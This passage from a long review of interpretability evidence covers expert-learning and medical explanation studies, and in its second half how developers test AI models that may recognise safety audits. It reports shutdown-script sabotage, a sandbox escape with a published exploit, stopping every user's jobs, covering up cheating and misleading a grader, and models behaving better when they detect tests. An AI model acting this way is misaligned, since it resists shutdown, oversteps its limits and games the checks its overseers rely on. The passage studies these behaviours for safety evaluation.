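| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because the standard error for eight gains, three ties and two losses with this average must be at least 0.3. The overall rise from 25% to 47% is still about 2.3 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

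The more serious doubt is about what caused the rise. Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players who studied other AlphaZero puzzles. The grandmasters saw only puzzles and solutions, and the researchers used the internal finding only to choose and group the puzzles. The players might have learned just as much from the same number of difficult AlphaZero positions picked at random. The researchers acknowledge that the first round may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves, though they think players this strong do so anyway.

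The experiment with the older version of AlphaZero included the missing control. That version learned much more from a concept's puzzles than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, which is some reason to think that grouping puzzles by concept matters for people too. It is unknown whether the grandmasters went on to win more games.

### Giving people the controls

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers choose edits themselves, whereas in the triage study the research team chose them. The participants worked with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and had to correct two faults chosen in advance. In one, text in a picture overrode what the picture showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards a lower-status one.

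For each image, a web page listed the SAE latents that contributed most to the prediction, with labels and example images. Participants first studied this list, then received a slider for each latent that could scale it anywhere from zero to double. All eight corrected both faults, after an average of 2.1 attempts on the first and 1.5 on the second. Seven did so by suppressing suspicious latents. Before they had the sliders, participants who strongly trusted the explanations did so because the explanations sounded plausible. Afterwards, six of the eight based their trust on what happened when they moved a slider.

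The perfect score is weak evidence of the tool's usefulness, because the page displayed the correct label and the faults were easy to see. Someone who knows the right answer can keep moving sliders until it appears. One participant corrected the first fault on the fourth try without recognising the problem or the latent responsible. Everyone also got the list before the sliders and did the tasks in the same order, so practice may explain some of the change. Nobody checked whether a correction for one image helped or harmed others, although three participants raised that concern.

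### When clinicians and patients see explanations

Medicine has the best evidence on whether explanations improve people's decisions. The explanation is often a heat map that marks the parts of a scan that influenced a prediction. A good experiment has three conditions: no AI, the AI's prediction alone, and the prediction with an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes such an experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the prediction alone, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Without the prediction-only condition, the whole six-point gain would have seemed to come from the explanation.

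*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, another 2026 review, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

One reason for the spread may be that explanations can either raise or lower trust when the AI is wrong. A convincing explanation of bad advice can create undeserved trust, which *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) calls the "white box paradox". But two studies in the 2026 review found that explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust. An outcome test should therefore include cases where the AI is wrong and count how often people follow its advice in those cases.

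People without medical training may benefit more from explanations. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025), lay readers answered questions about radiology reports with an AI's help, and their final answers were right more often when the prediction came with an explanation.

More accurate forecasts don't always change clinicians' decisions. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues randomly varied whether and how clinicians saw an AI's estimate of a patient's risk of dying. The estimates made the clinicians' own forecasts more accurate, but didn't change whether they would refer patients to palliative care or discuss patients' wishes for future treatment. The estimates came without explanations, which the researchers propose to add in later work.

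There is even less evidence about patients' own outcomes. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) reports a trial that measured them, in which an AI warning system replaced conventional warning scores on hospital wards. The researchers conclude that the system may improve outcomes, but they didn't assign patients at random. They also examined explainability only after the trial, so any benefit came from the warnings rather than from explanations of them. Heat maps are weaker findings than features that have passed patching tests, and these studies don't show whether a causally tested explanation would help more.

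### Should practical results be the standard?

Some interpretability researchers want the field to judge its work by outcome tests. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why the company's interpretability team stopped aiming for a complete account of how networks compute. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), measuring progress by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. In hindsight, the team learned little from those scores about what SAEs were good for. It learned more when it predicted that probes built on SAE latents would cope better with unfamiliar data and found that they mostly didn't.

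The team now recommends proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can test yet, such as controlling a much more capable model. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished solving maths problems, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, without examining its internals, and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they tested this explanation by adding that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied.

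Orgad and colleagues propose judging a study by how precisely it specifies an action and how well it demonstrates that the action works. They rate the AlphaZero study highly on both, which seems generous for an experiment with four players and no control group. They also want internal methods to work across different settings without damaging other abilities, and to beat prompting and extra training. *AxBench* found that internal methods often don't beat these alternatives at steering. Orgad and colleagues don't ask every study to have an immediate use, since exploratory work can supply ideas that later studies apply.

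A standard based on results could still discourage the work that matters most in the long run. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Google DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce rare, large breakthroughs, but thinks researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it.

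Joshi and colleagues make a different objection, that success on a proxy task carries over to the real goal only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the proxy and fail at the goal. For example, one triage probe might respond to danger, and another to the way a physician writes up a textbook emergency. Both could score above 0.9 on the physician-written cases, but only the first would help with patients' own messages. Joshi and colleagues cite real successes that didn't last, including edits to a model's stored facts that disappear when someone rephrases the question, and steering that goes wrong on unfamiliar inputs. They accept that knowing a method works may be enough for exploration, but argue that for safety-critical uses people need to know why it works so they can tell when it will stop working.

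Google DeepMind's team also warns that a lie detector that reacts only to open admissions such as "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically. Both groups therefore want tests on new kinds of data, and both cite the failure of SAE probes on such data. Google DeepMind's team sees the failure as evidence for the value of proxy tasks, which exposed a weakness that reconstruction scores did not reveal. Joshi and colleagues consider it predictable, because the training data never settled which features ought to carry over. They want researchers to state the assumptions under which a result should generalise, so that a failure can be traced to a particular assumption.

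People need less causal understanding of a finding if they can run the outcome test where they intend to use the result. A hospital that wants an alarm for its own wards can try it alongside a plain text classifier on the next few thousand messages, then compare how many hazards each finds and how much of the nurses' time each takes. It can adopt the better one without knowing why it works. A second hospital, whose patients write in another language, can't rely on those results. If it has to decide before collecting its own messages, it needs to know whether the alarm responds to the danger described or to English words that usually go with it.

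## Evidence used in decisions to release a model

A developer about to release a model has to predict how it will behave with people who haven't used it yet. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), safety tests help determine whether a model is ready, which safeguards go with it, and what the next round of safety training should cover.

Such tests can mislead if the model recognises them as tests. For example, it might refuse to help a criminal only because it has identified the criminal as fictional. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for any sign, in the model's text or activations, that it is treating a situation as a test. The term implies nothing about consciousness.

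### How a reading enters the decision

Anthropic's system cards rely heavily on automated audits, in which one AI system invents scenarios and plays the user, and another scores the transcripts for misconduct. A low score supports release only if the model would behave about as well in ordinary use. Internal evidence bears on that condition:

1. **Audit.** The model seldom misbehaves in the test scenarios.
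2. **Reading.** Its activations show signs of recognising a test in some share of them.
3. **Suppression.** Researchers weaken those signs and measure how much the behaviour changes.
4. **Judgement.** People decide whether the audit result is likely to hold outside the test.
5. **Release recommendation.** They advise the company to release the model, restrict it or train it further.

The reading is therefore evidence about how far to trust another test, and it is one of many considerations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how specialist teams reported on the model's dangerous capabilities, a separate team criticised their report, and the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer chose the level of protection. For the risk that the model could do AI research by itself, benchmarks could no longer rule out the next level, so the decision relied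 mainly on staff impressions and a survey. The alignment assessment, which included the internal evidence, found that some behaviours had got worse, but Anthropic concluded that none was serious enough to affect its deployment assessment.

### Suppressing signs of awareness

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, was the company's first to include interpretability tests. Apollo Research, an outside organisation, had tested the model and found little deception. But according to Fortune (2025), Apollo couldn't rule out that the model's awareness of being tested partly explained the low rates.

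Features for "fake or suspicious content" and for AI safety grew stronger during Sonnet 4.5's training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that such features were also active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic's researchers weakened SAE latents of this kind, along with directions computed from contrasting prompts. The model then mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

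Anthropic decided not to publish Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on a set of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model showed awareness that it was being tested. According to a system card passage that Willison quotes, the model had often written that the scenarios were tests, and the set contained only three basic stories, so Anthropic expected it to recognise the rest without saying so. The evidence of awareness came from the model's own text, so Anthropic did not need to examine its internal representations.

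For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran suppression tests on automated audits, on scenarios that tempt a model to act against its operator, and on questions about deception, flattery and biology. A lower score on the biology questions would suggest that the edit had damaged the model, while a higher score would suggest that the model had been holding back knowledge. The system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour overall. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR named evaluation awareness as its main concern with the alignment assessment and rated its agreement with the claim that the model can't hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain".

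Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes the controls in more detail. The researchers computed three directions, each from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether an agent recognised a test, whether anyone was monitoring the output, or whether an agent behaved differently when unobserved. They computed control directions the same way from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. These control directions are the stricter kind of placebo, although Anthropic calls them random. The researchers also kept the edits weak enough that odd or broken outputs stayed negligible.

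Weakening the three awareness directions made the model mention tests less and moderately increased its average misbehaviour. Cooperation with users who wanted to cause harm rose most. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The control directions had smaller or non-significant effects. Even with the edits, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without them. This comparison favours the two older models, because their own awareness was not weakened and may have improved their behaviour.

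The extra cooperation with harmful users may come from a general drop in suspicion rather than from lost awareness of being tested. A direction that separates tests from ordinary situations could also represent general suspicion, as the Sonnet 4.5 feature for "fake or suspicious content" might. A less suspicious model could be more willing to help a harmful user whether or not it recognised a test. Researchers could check this by making the same edit while the model responds to harmful requests from real conversations in which it shows no sign of suspecting a test. If refusals fell just as much there, the audit result would be weak evidence about the effect of awareness.

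The experiment could also understate the effect of awareness, because a model that stops mentioning tests may still represent them in directions that the edit didn't change. The researchers edited an early version of Mythos Preview and used slightly different scenarios from those in the main audit, so the result applies to the final model only if the two versions respond similarly.

### How often Mythos Preview recognised a test

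To count cases in which the model recognised a test without mentioning it, Anthropic used an activation verbaliser like the one in a natural language autoencoder. The researchers applied it at the point where each of the model's replies begins. They first removed scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. The resulting figure depends heavily on what they counted:

| What Anthropic counted | Share with signs of awareness |
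|---|---|
| Single turns in the audits | 7.6%, with another 9.4% ambiguous |
| Separate conversations in the audits | about 29%, counting only unspoken awareness |
| Whole investigations, which can contain several conversations | more than half |
| Single turns in real coding sessions at Anthropic | about 0.3% |

The model has more chances to show awareness in longer units. If every turn had an independent 7.6% chance of showing it, 27% of four-turn conversations would contain at least one sign. Closing discussions, in which the auditor sometimes talked openly about evaluation, also inflate the figure for whole investigations.

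The coding sessions serve as a control. The verbaliser's output indicated awareness of being tested in only seven of about 2,700 turns, which suggests that it doesn't do so indiscriminately. But ordinary coding rarely involves situations like shutdown threats or uranium sales, and Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

The researchers also built a probe for test awareness, but found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbaliser's results. They were more confident about transcripts that both tools flagged, and published four examples in which the probe's reading was among its top 5%. If the two tools were unrelated and the verbaliser flagged 1,000 turns, about 50 of those would still fall in the probe's top 5% by chance. The four examples illustrate what unspoken awareness might look like, but they can't validate the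 29% figure.

Anthropic nevertheless considered 29% low enough, together with its other evidence, to believe that it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations. However, awareness was especially common when the model faced shutdown, had great autonomy in a high-stakes setting, or discovered something unethical or dangerous. Those are situations in which a developer most needs the audit to be realistic. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores in these situations and in others, but the situations also differ in how strongly they encourage misbehaviour, so similar scores don't rule out an effect of awareness.

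### A release recommendation made in 24 hours

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from its own staff for a day. Previously, staff could use a new version as soon as tests during training looked good enough. For Mythos Preview, a team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen checks before the model could act inside the company's systems. One was an audit in which the team suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. In others, the team replayed a week of real coding requests and tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that define it.

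The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. It combined the findings into a recommendation to proceed, which research leaders reviewed. The first version went into internal use on 24 February.

The company then used the model internally, which tested that recommendation. Early versions caused a few dozen significant incidents. In one, the model escaped from a secured computer, as a simulated user had asked, and then published details of its exploit on obscure public websites without being asked. In another, it stopped every user's evaluation jobs when a researcher had asked it to stop one. The 24-hour review had not caught the most concerning behaviours.

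Anthropic attributes this partly to the difficulty of simulating long sessions on networked computers and partly to the rarity of the worst behaviour. Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested solves neither problem. It may make the model treat a short, artificial scenario as real, but the scenario still doesn't reproduce a day's work on a company's servers. Anthropic still considers the review worthwhile and plans to run more checks inside the software that its staff use.

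The internal evidence apparently changed neither release decision. The review recommended allowing internal use, which Anthropic would previously have allowed without a review. Anthropic later restricted the model to a small group of partners because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. The suppression result therefore informed the process but did not clearly lead to an action, as Orgad and colleagues use the term.

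### Readings of concealment

Internal readings also help investigators in these audits interpret misconduct they have already found. The Opus 4.6 audit used activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs (maps of how features influence one another) to investigate behaviour. The Anthropic card's case studies include misreported tool results and unexpected switches of language.

In one case from the Mythos Preview audit, a model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer, and submitted it. It also widened its stated margin of error so the result wouldn't look suspicious. Anthropic found no worrying features active when the model wrote the search, and took this as a sign that the search was an accident. Features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding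 suspicion were active during the cover-up. The verbaliser's descriptions were consistent with this feature evidence.

That agreement adds little evidence about the cover-up, because the model had written openly about how to avoid suspicion and both tools were reading activations from that text. The readings are more useful for the search, where the text leaves the motive unclear, but inferring the motive from them depends on the tools not having missed anything.

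In another case, a model had to complete a task without macros, used them anyway, and added an unused line of code declaring that it had used none. The verbaliser described this as a trick to mislead an automated grader, though the model's written reasoning gave no sign of that. Anthropic states that it did not test whether this hidden reasoning affected what the model did, so the verbaliser's description suggests a motive but does not establish that the model acted on it.

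### The 43% figure for Claude Mythos 5.2

Models' awareness of being tested remained a concern between April and November. Anthropic described this awareness as significant in Claude Mythos 5, said the model did not always put it into words, and introduced more detailed measurements. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, although the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

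For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 1 meant no sign of awareness, 2 to 5 meant the evidence was weak or the awareness wasn't connected to anything the model did, and 6 or more meant the tools' readings connected it to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6. The figures for three earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

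cheema objects that the system card leaves the prevalence of awareness unclear and gives little or no estimate of how it changes behaviour, in direction or in size. The objection seems right. The 43% isn't a full count of awareness, because it excludes transcripts in which the model recognised a test but did nothing about it. For the same reason, it isn't comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview. Nor does it measure an effect. A "concrete choice" could be a refusal, a remark about the test or a decision to treat the scenario as a game, and the judge inferred the connection from readings, which rarely stated causal relations in the CHIVE study.

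An invented example shows why the size of the effect matters. Suppose that 430 of 1,000 audit transcripts show awareness, and that the model misbehaves in 2 of those and in 10 of the other 570. The audit reports a rate of 1.2%. The rate without awareness depends on what the model would have done in the 430:

```
it would have behaved as in the other 570     (10 + 7.5) / 1,000  = 1.8%
it would have misbehaved in 20% of the 430    (10 + 86) / 1,000   = 9.6%
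```

The second case is possible if the model recognises the most tempting scenarios most easily. Both cases are compatible with a figure of 43%, but they could lead to different release recommendations. A suppression test with good controls would help determine which case applies.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), published a day before cheema's post, reports a small behavioural test of the effect. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). In a scenario that tempted the model to cheat, adding one sentence that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

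The drop is large, but peralice calls the work very tentative and chose the sentence because it seemed likely to be revealing. The scenario was also an obvious trap. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so its good behaviour in traps may not carry over to real work.

### Comparisons with real use at other developers

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared agents' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's objective changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. The sentence in peralice's experiment both announced a test and hinted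 at its objective, so either the announcement or the hint could have caused the drop in cheating.

According to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini behaved less ethically when it recognised a scenario as artificial and took it for a puzzle or a hacking contest. A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research found the opposite effect, that reasoning about evaluation reduced covert actions. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* steered open models towards and away from test awareness and found that the effect on safety differed between models. A developer therefore can't assume that test awareness always makes audit results look too good.

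OpenAI's comparison has an advantage over suppression because it measures the gap between tests and real use without anyone having to find the right direction in the activations. But it works only for decisions that come up in real use. A developer can't wait for thousands of real blackmail attempts before judging a model, so an internal edit may be one of the few options for such cases. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses the Sonnet 4.5 suppression test as its motivating example of practical work on model internals.

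Outside evaluators often judge a model by its behaviour. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research using ordinary access to the model through Anthropic's API and information from the company, including a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. This access lets an evaluator send prompts and read replies, but not edit activations. METR discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave government organisations and other outside groups access to test risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and included their results in its overall risk assessment.

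### How far Anthropic relies on its monitors

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into tools of this kind. Developers have mostly caught misconduct by reading what models write, including their written reasoning, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

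Anthropic already runs monitors on models in use that are based on tools for translating activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For a release decision, a sign of a problem is therefore more useful than a failure to find one. If a reading suggests that a model is hiding something, investigators can look at the transcript, change the scenario or edit the activations to check whether the reading is right. If the tools find nothing, the developer still needs other grounds for releasing the model.

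## Combining the tests into one argument

A company about to repair its screener usually has results from a behavioural test, a labelled feature, a few edits and perhaps a trial. Each result bears on a different claim. Adding them up doesn't show that the evidence is strong overall, because a strong result for one claim can't make up for a missing test of another.

Suppose the company argues that its screener discriminates through a "female applicant" feature and that removing the feature would improve hiring. All four claims (label, use, scope and benefit) must be true for the argument to hold, so its chance of holding can't exceed that of the least likely claim and is normally lower. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If the company has never run an outcome test and gives the benefit claim a 50% chance,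 the argument has a 50% chance even when the other three claims are certain, so more patching would be wasted effort.

Some decisions depend on fewer claims. The company could try the edit on a random half of its applications and keep it if hiring improves, even if the feature's label is wrong. But it couldn't then tell a regulator that it had removed gender from its decisions.

### What each pattern of results allows

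In the table, "input effect" means that changing the name changes the recommendation, and "readable" means that the feature tracks gender on new CVs. Installation and removal use natural values, so a steering result at ten times the usual strength doesn't count. A dash means that nobody has run the test.

| Input effect | Readable | Installation | Removal | Outcome | What one may say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
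| Yes | – | – | – | – | The name changes recommendations on CVs like these. The internal cause is unknown. |
| No | Yes | No | No | – | The screener represents gender, with no sign that it uses this feature here. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | The screener uses the feature, but other effects of the name seem to cancel it on average. |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | – | The name works by another route, or the edit missed part of this one. |
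| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – | The feature can produce the gap, but other routes may keep the gap open without it. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | – | The feature matters only in combination with other signals. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | The screener uses the feature on the CVs tested. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The explanation holds, but the repair doesn't help. |
| Yes | – | – | – | Yes | The repair helps where the company tried it, for unknown reasons. |

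The answer is "yes" only if the whole confidence interval lies above the smallest effect that would matter, and "no" only if the whole interval lies below it. If the interval includes that value, the result is inconclusive, as it is for removing Che and Li's two entity latents.

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, give a rule for the "readable" column: "Prompt-active alone is not enough." Their atlas is a set of features trained on several familiar models at once and labelled only once. To audit a new model, they fit a linear map from the atlas features to the new model's activations. The familiar models' activations determine which features are active on a prompt, so a feature can be active even if the new model computes nothing similar. Wu and Che therefore count an active feature as evidence about the new model only if the map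 gives it substantial weight in that model, it is associated with the difference in behaviour, or editing it changes the output.

Those three alternatives aren't equally strong. The map and the match with behaviour are associations, and only the edit tests whether the model uses the representation. Wu and Che implicitly accept this, since they ask for an intervention whenever a report makes a causal claim about the new model.

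Their own experiment also shows how a control can be too easy to pass. They trained models to promote a fictional dessert brand, among other hidden aims, and an edit cut the rate of this behaviour from 100% to zero. On unrelated prompts the rate was already zero before the edit, so the edit could not have lowered it. Checking whether the edited answers were still useful would have been a harder test. Wu and Che acknowledge that such edits can make answers generic.

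### Grading how far a claim has got

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework from 2026, grades claims that a certain part of a network carries out a certain computation. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* page describes five tiers, partly modelled on the way medical bodies grade clinical evidence:

| Tier | Main evidence needed, on top of the tier before |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined feature, a prediction that could fail, and at least one measurement |
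| Causally suggestive | Removing the feature changes the behaviour by more than a random control of the same size, and by enough to matter |
| Mechanistically supported | The feature also reproduces the behaviour, the edit mostly spares unrelated behaviour, and the result repeats |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result holds on new kinds of prompt or another model size |
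| Validated within scope | Researchers know what every component does, have confirmed a new numerical prediction, and have tested where the explanation stops working |

A claim moves up a tier only when it meets every condition for the next one, so its weakest kind of evidence limits how high it can go. For example, a claim stays at "proposed" if its patching results are excellent but based on an unreliable measurement.

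Two other verdicts are outside the ladder. A claim is "disconfirmed" if a prediction failed or the effect came from the measuring procedure. It is "underdetermined" if several explanations fit equally well. The page's example of an underdetermined claim concerns a circuit, or group of cooperating components, that helps a model write documentation for code. The patching results fit two explanations: the circuit might track variable names, or it might copy from a fixed position. The claim about the screener's feature would also be underdetermined if nobody had tried CVs that separate gender from career breaks.

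The ladder requires evidence from removal before evidence from installation, which is awkward for features with backups. Llama's known–unknown direction would probably not get past the bottom tier despite strong evidence of sufficiency. The tiers also leave out the benefit claim, and their labels are not yet stable. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* puts "triangulated" below "mechanistically supported" and states that no published paper has reached "validated", but the Verdicts page gives two examples of "validated" from toy models. An auditor who uses a tier name should list the evidence next to it.

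### When agreement between methods counts

Suppose a method supports a true claim 80% of the time and a false claim 10% of the time, and a particular claim has a 20% chance of being true before testing. One positive result raises that chance to 67%. A positive result from a second method with the same error rates raises it to 94% if the two methods' errors are independent. If both methods always make errors on the same cases, the chance stays at 67%.

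Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4* page requires methods that fail for different reasons. Its best example is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated sequence. If "Maria Lopez" appeared earlier in the text, the head helps the model write "Lopez" the next time it sees "Maria". Researchers found the same heads by looking at what they attend to, analysing their weights, following their development during training, and removing them.

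Running two variants of patching is closer to repeating one test than to running two independent ones. One variant might replace a feature's value with an average and the other with the value from a random CV, but both assume that overwriting a value reveals what it normally does. If the edit activates a pathway that is normally inactive, both can give the same wrong answer. Running both is still worthwhile, because a disagreement would show that the result depends on how the value was replaced. Mechanistic Validity cites a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small whose score fell below 50% when researchers neutralised the rest of the network in a different way.

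Different methods can also share a flaw. If the men's names on the screener's test CVs also suggest a higher social class than the women's, an effect of class will look like an effect of gender in both the behavioural test and the patching experiment, because both use the same pairs of CVs. Agreement between the two is good evidence that something about the names affects the screener's recommendations, but no evidence that the cause is gender rather than class.

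*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) proposes a tool that would help to find such shared faults. It would record which assumptions, experiments and earlier claims each claim depends on, so that researchers could see what else is in doubt when one of them fails. The paper describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same network behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods prevented a direct comparison.

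Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, uses "triangulation" for agreement across languages. For a proposed mechanism to pass, removing it must weaken the behaviour, patching it must transfer the behaviour, and both effects must hold when the same content appears in other languages. Patching features that only identify the language must leave the answer almost unchanged. The components can differ between languages as long as they play the same role, and the mechanism must pass in its worst language as well as on average.

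For the screener, this would mean repeating the edits on Maria's CV in French and German. Passing would strengthen the scope claim more than it would increase confidence in patching itself, since every test involves replacing activations. If a gender feature lowers women's interview rate only on German CVs, it isn't a general mechanism, but it is still a real problem for women who apply in German.

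### Fixing the test in advance

A researcher who tries many layers, features and edit strengths will find some large effects by luck. The usual protection is to divide the CVs into two sets. The researcher uses the first set to choose the feature, layer, edit, measure and smallest effect that would count, writes these choices down, and then runs a single final test on the second set. As with probes, all of an applicant's CVs should be in the same set, and so should all CVs for the same job advert.

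Long sets the pass mark using placebos, which are random circuits or circuits chosen because they predict something irrelevant. If a 5% rate of false passes is acceptable, the pass mark is set so that about 5% of the placebos pass.

Testing many latents at once needs a further correction. If a researcher tests 10,000 latents that all have no effect, about 500 will pass at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each latent has to pass at 0.0005%. This widens its interval from about 2 standard errors on each side to about 4.6. It is often more efficient to pick one latent using the first set of CVs and test only that one on the second.

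Another problem is looking at the results before the test has finished. An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the researcher chose the sample size in advance. Someone who checks after every case and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero will eventually find an "effect" even if there is none. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest version compares with the fixed-size interval like this:

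```
sample size fixed in advance     mean ± √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )
valid at every look              mean ± √( ln(2/δ_n) / 2n ),   δ_n = 6δ / (π² n²)
```

Here n is the number of cases so far and δ is the accepted chance of error, such as 0.05. The δ_n add up to δ over all possible looks, so the chance that the interval ever misses the true average is at most δ. With 2,000 cases, the margin is 0.030 for the fixed-size interval and 0.070 for the always-valid one.

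A more efficient version places a hypothetical bet against each possible value of the average. If a value is correct, its bet is fair, and the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 is at most 5%. The interval therefore contains every value whose bet hasn't yet reached 20 times the starting money. When the scores vary little, wrong values drop out quickly. In GPT-2 small, Asiaee tested whether restoring 13 attention heads recovered at least 90% of the model's preference for the right name. Confirming this took 102 cases with the betting method and 1,875 with the simple method.

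The framework also lets researchers concentrate on edits that seem to cause failures. If a researcher raises one kind of edit from 10% of the planned tests to 40%, each of those results counts for a quarter as much as it would in a plain average, so that the average still reflects the original plan.

A precise estimate of a test's average result doesn't show that the test was well chosen. In a digit-recognition network, Asiaee cut one layer from 512 units to 256 and compared the smaller network with the original while swapping unit values between images. The two networks agreed on 99.0% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Both figures can be precise, but the smaller network's measured fidelity depends on the swap probability. Asiaee notes that the method reliably estimates a stated average but doesn't establish that the average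 identifies the right causal structure. Researchers still have to defend their identification assumptions separately.

### An audit that fails on the measure

Lan and colleagues illustrate auditing with an imaginary study. Its researchers used patching to find the components that let a model recognise possible heart attacks in short descriptions of patients. The auditors go through nine steps:

1. **Define the behaviour.** The model should answer "urgent" when it reads about symptoms such as chest pressure with pain spreading to the arm.
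2. **Collect the materials.** They record the exact model, code, data and random seeds.
3. **Read the prompts.** The altered versions replace key symptoms with realistic alternatives.
4. **Test the alterations.** These lower the rate of correct "urgent" answers and still read naturally.
5. **Retrace the search.** The effects appear in the layers, heads and tokens that the study names.
6. **Record the baselines.** They run the original, altered and patched versions.
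7. **Reproduce the main results.** New seeds and held-out prompts give similar effects.
8. **Check the measure.** The study counts only the probability of "urgent". The auditors use the score for "urgent" minus the score for "non-urgent" instead, and several important-looking components now have no effect or a negative one.
9. **Decide.** The central claim fails, and clinicians can't rely on the study until someone repeats it with a suitable measure.

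An example with three possible answers shows how the two measures can disagree. The patch lowers only the score of an irrelevant third answer:

| | Score: urgent | Score: non-urgent | Score: other | Probability of "urgent" | Urgent minus non-urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 1 | 1 | 2 | 21% | 0 |
| After the patch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 42% | 0 |

The probability doubles, but the model is no closer to choosing "urgent" over "non-urgent". Step 7 could not have exposed this, because repeating an experiment with the same measure produces the same error. Probability is sometimes a better measure than the score difference, though. If the hospital's software sounds an alarm whenever the probability passes 40%, this patch would set it off, so the probability would be what matters to patients.

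### A full audit of the screener

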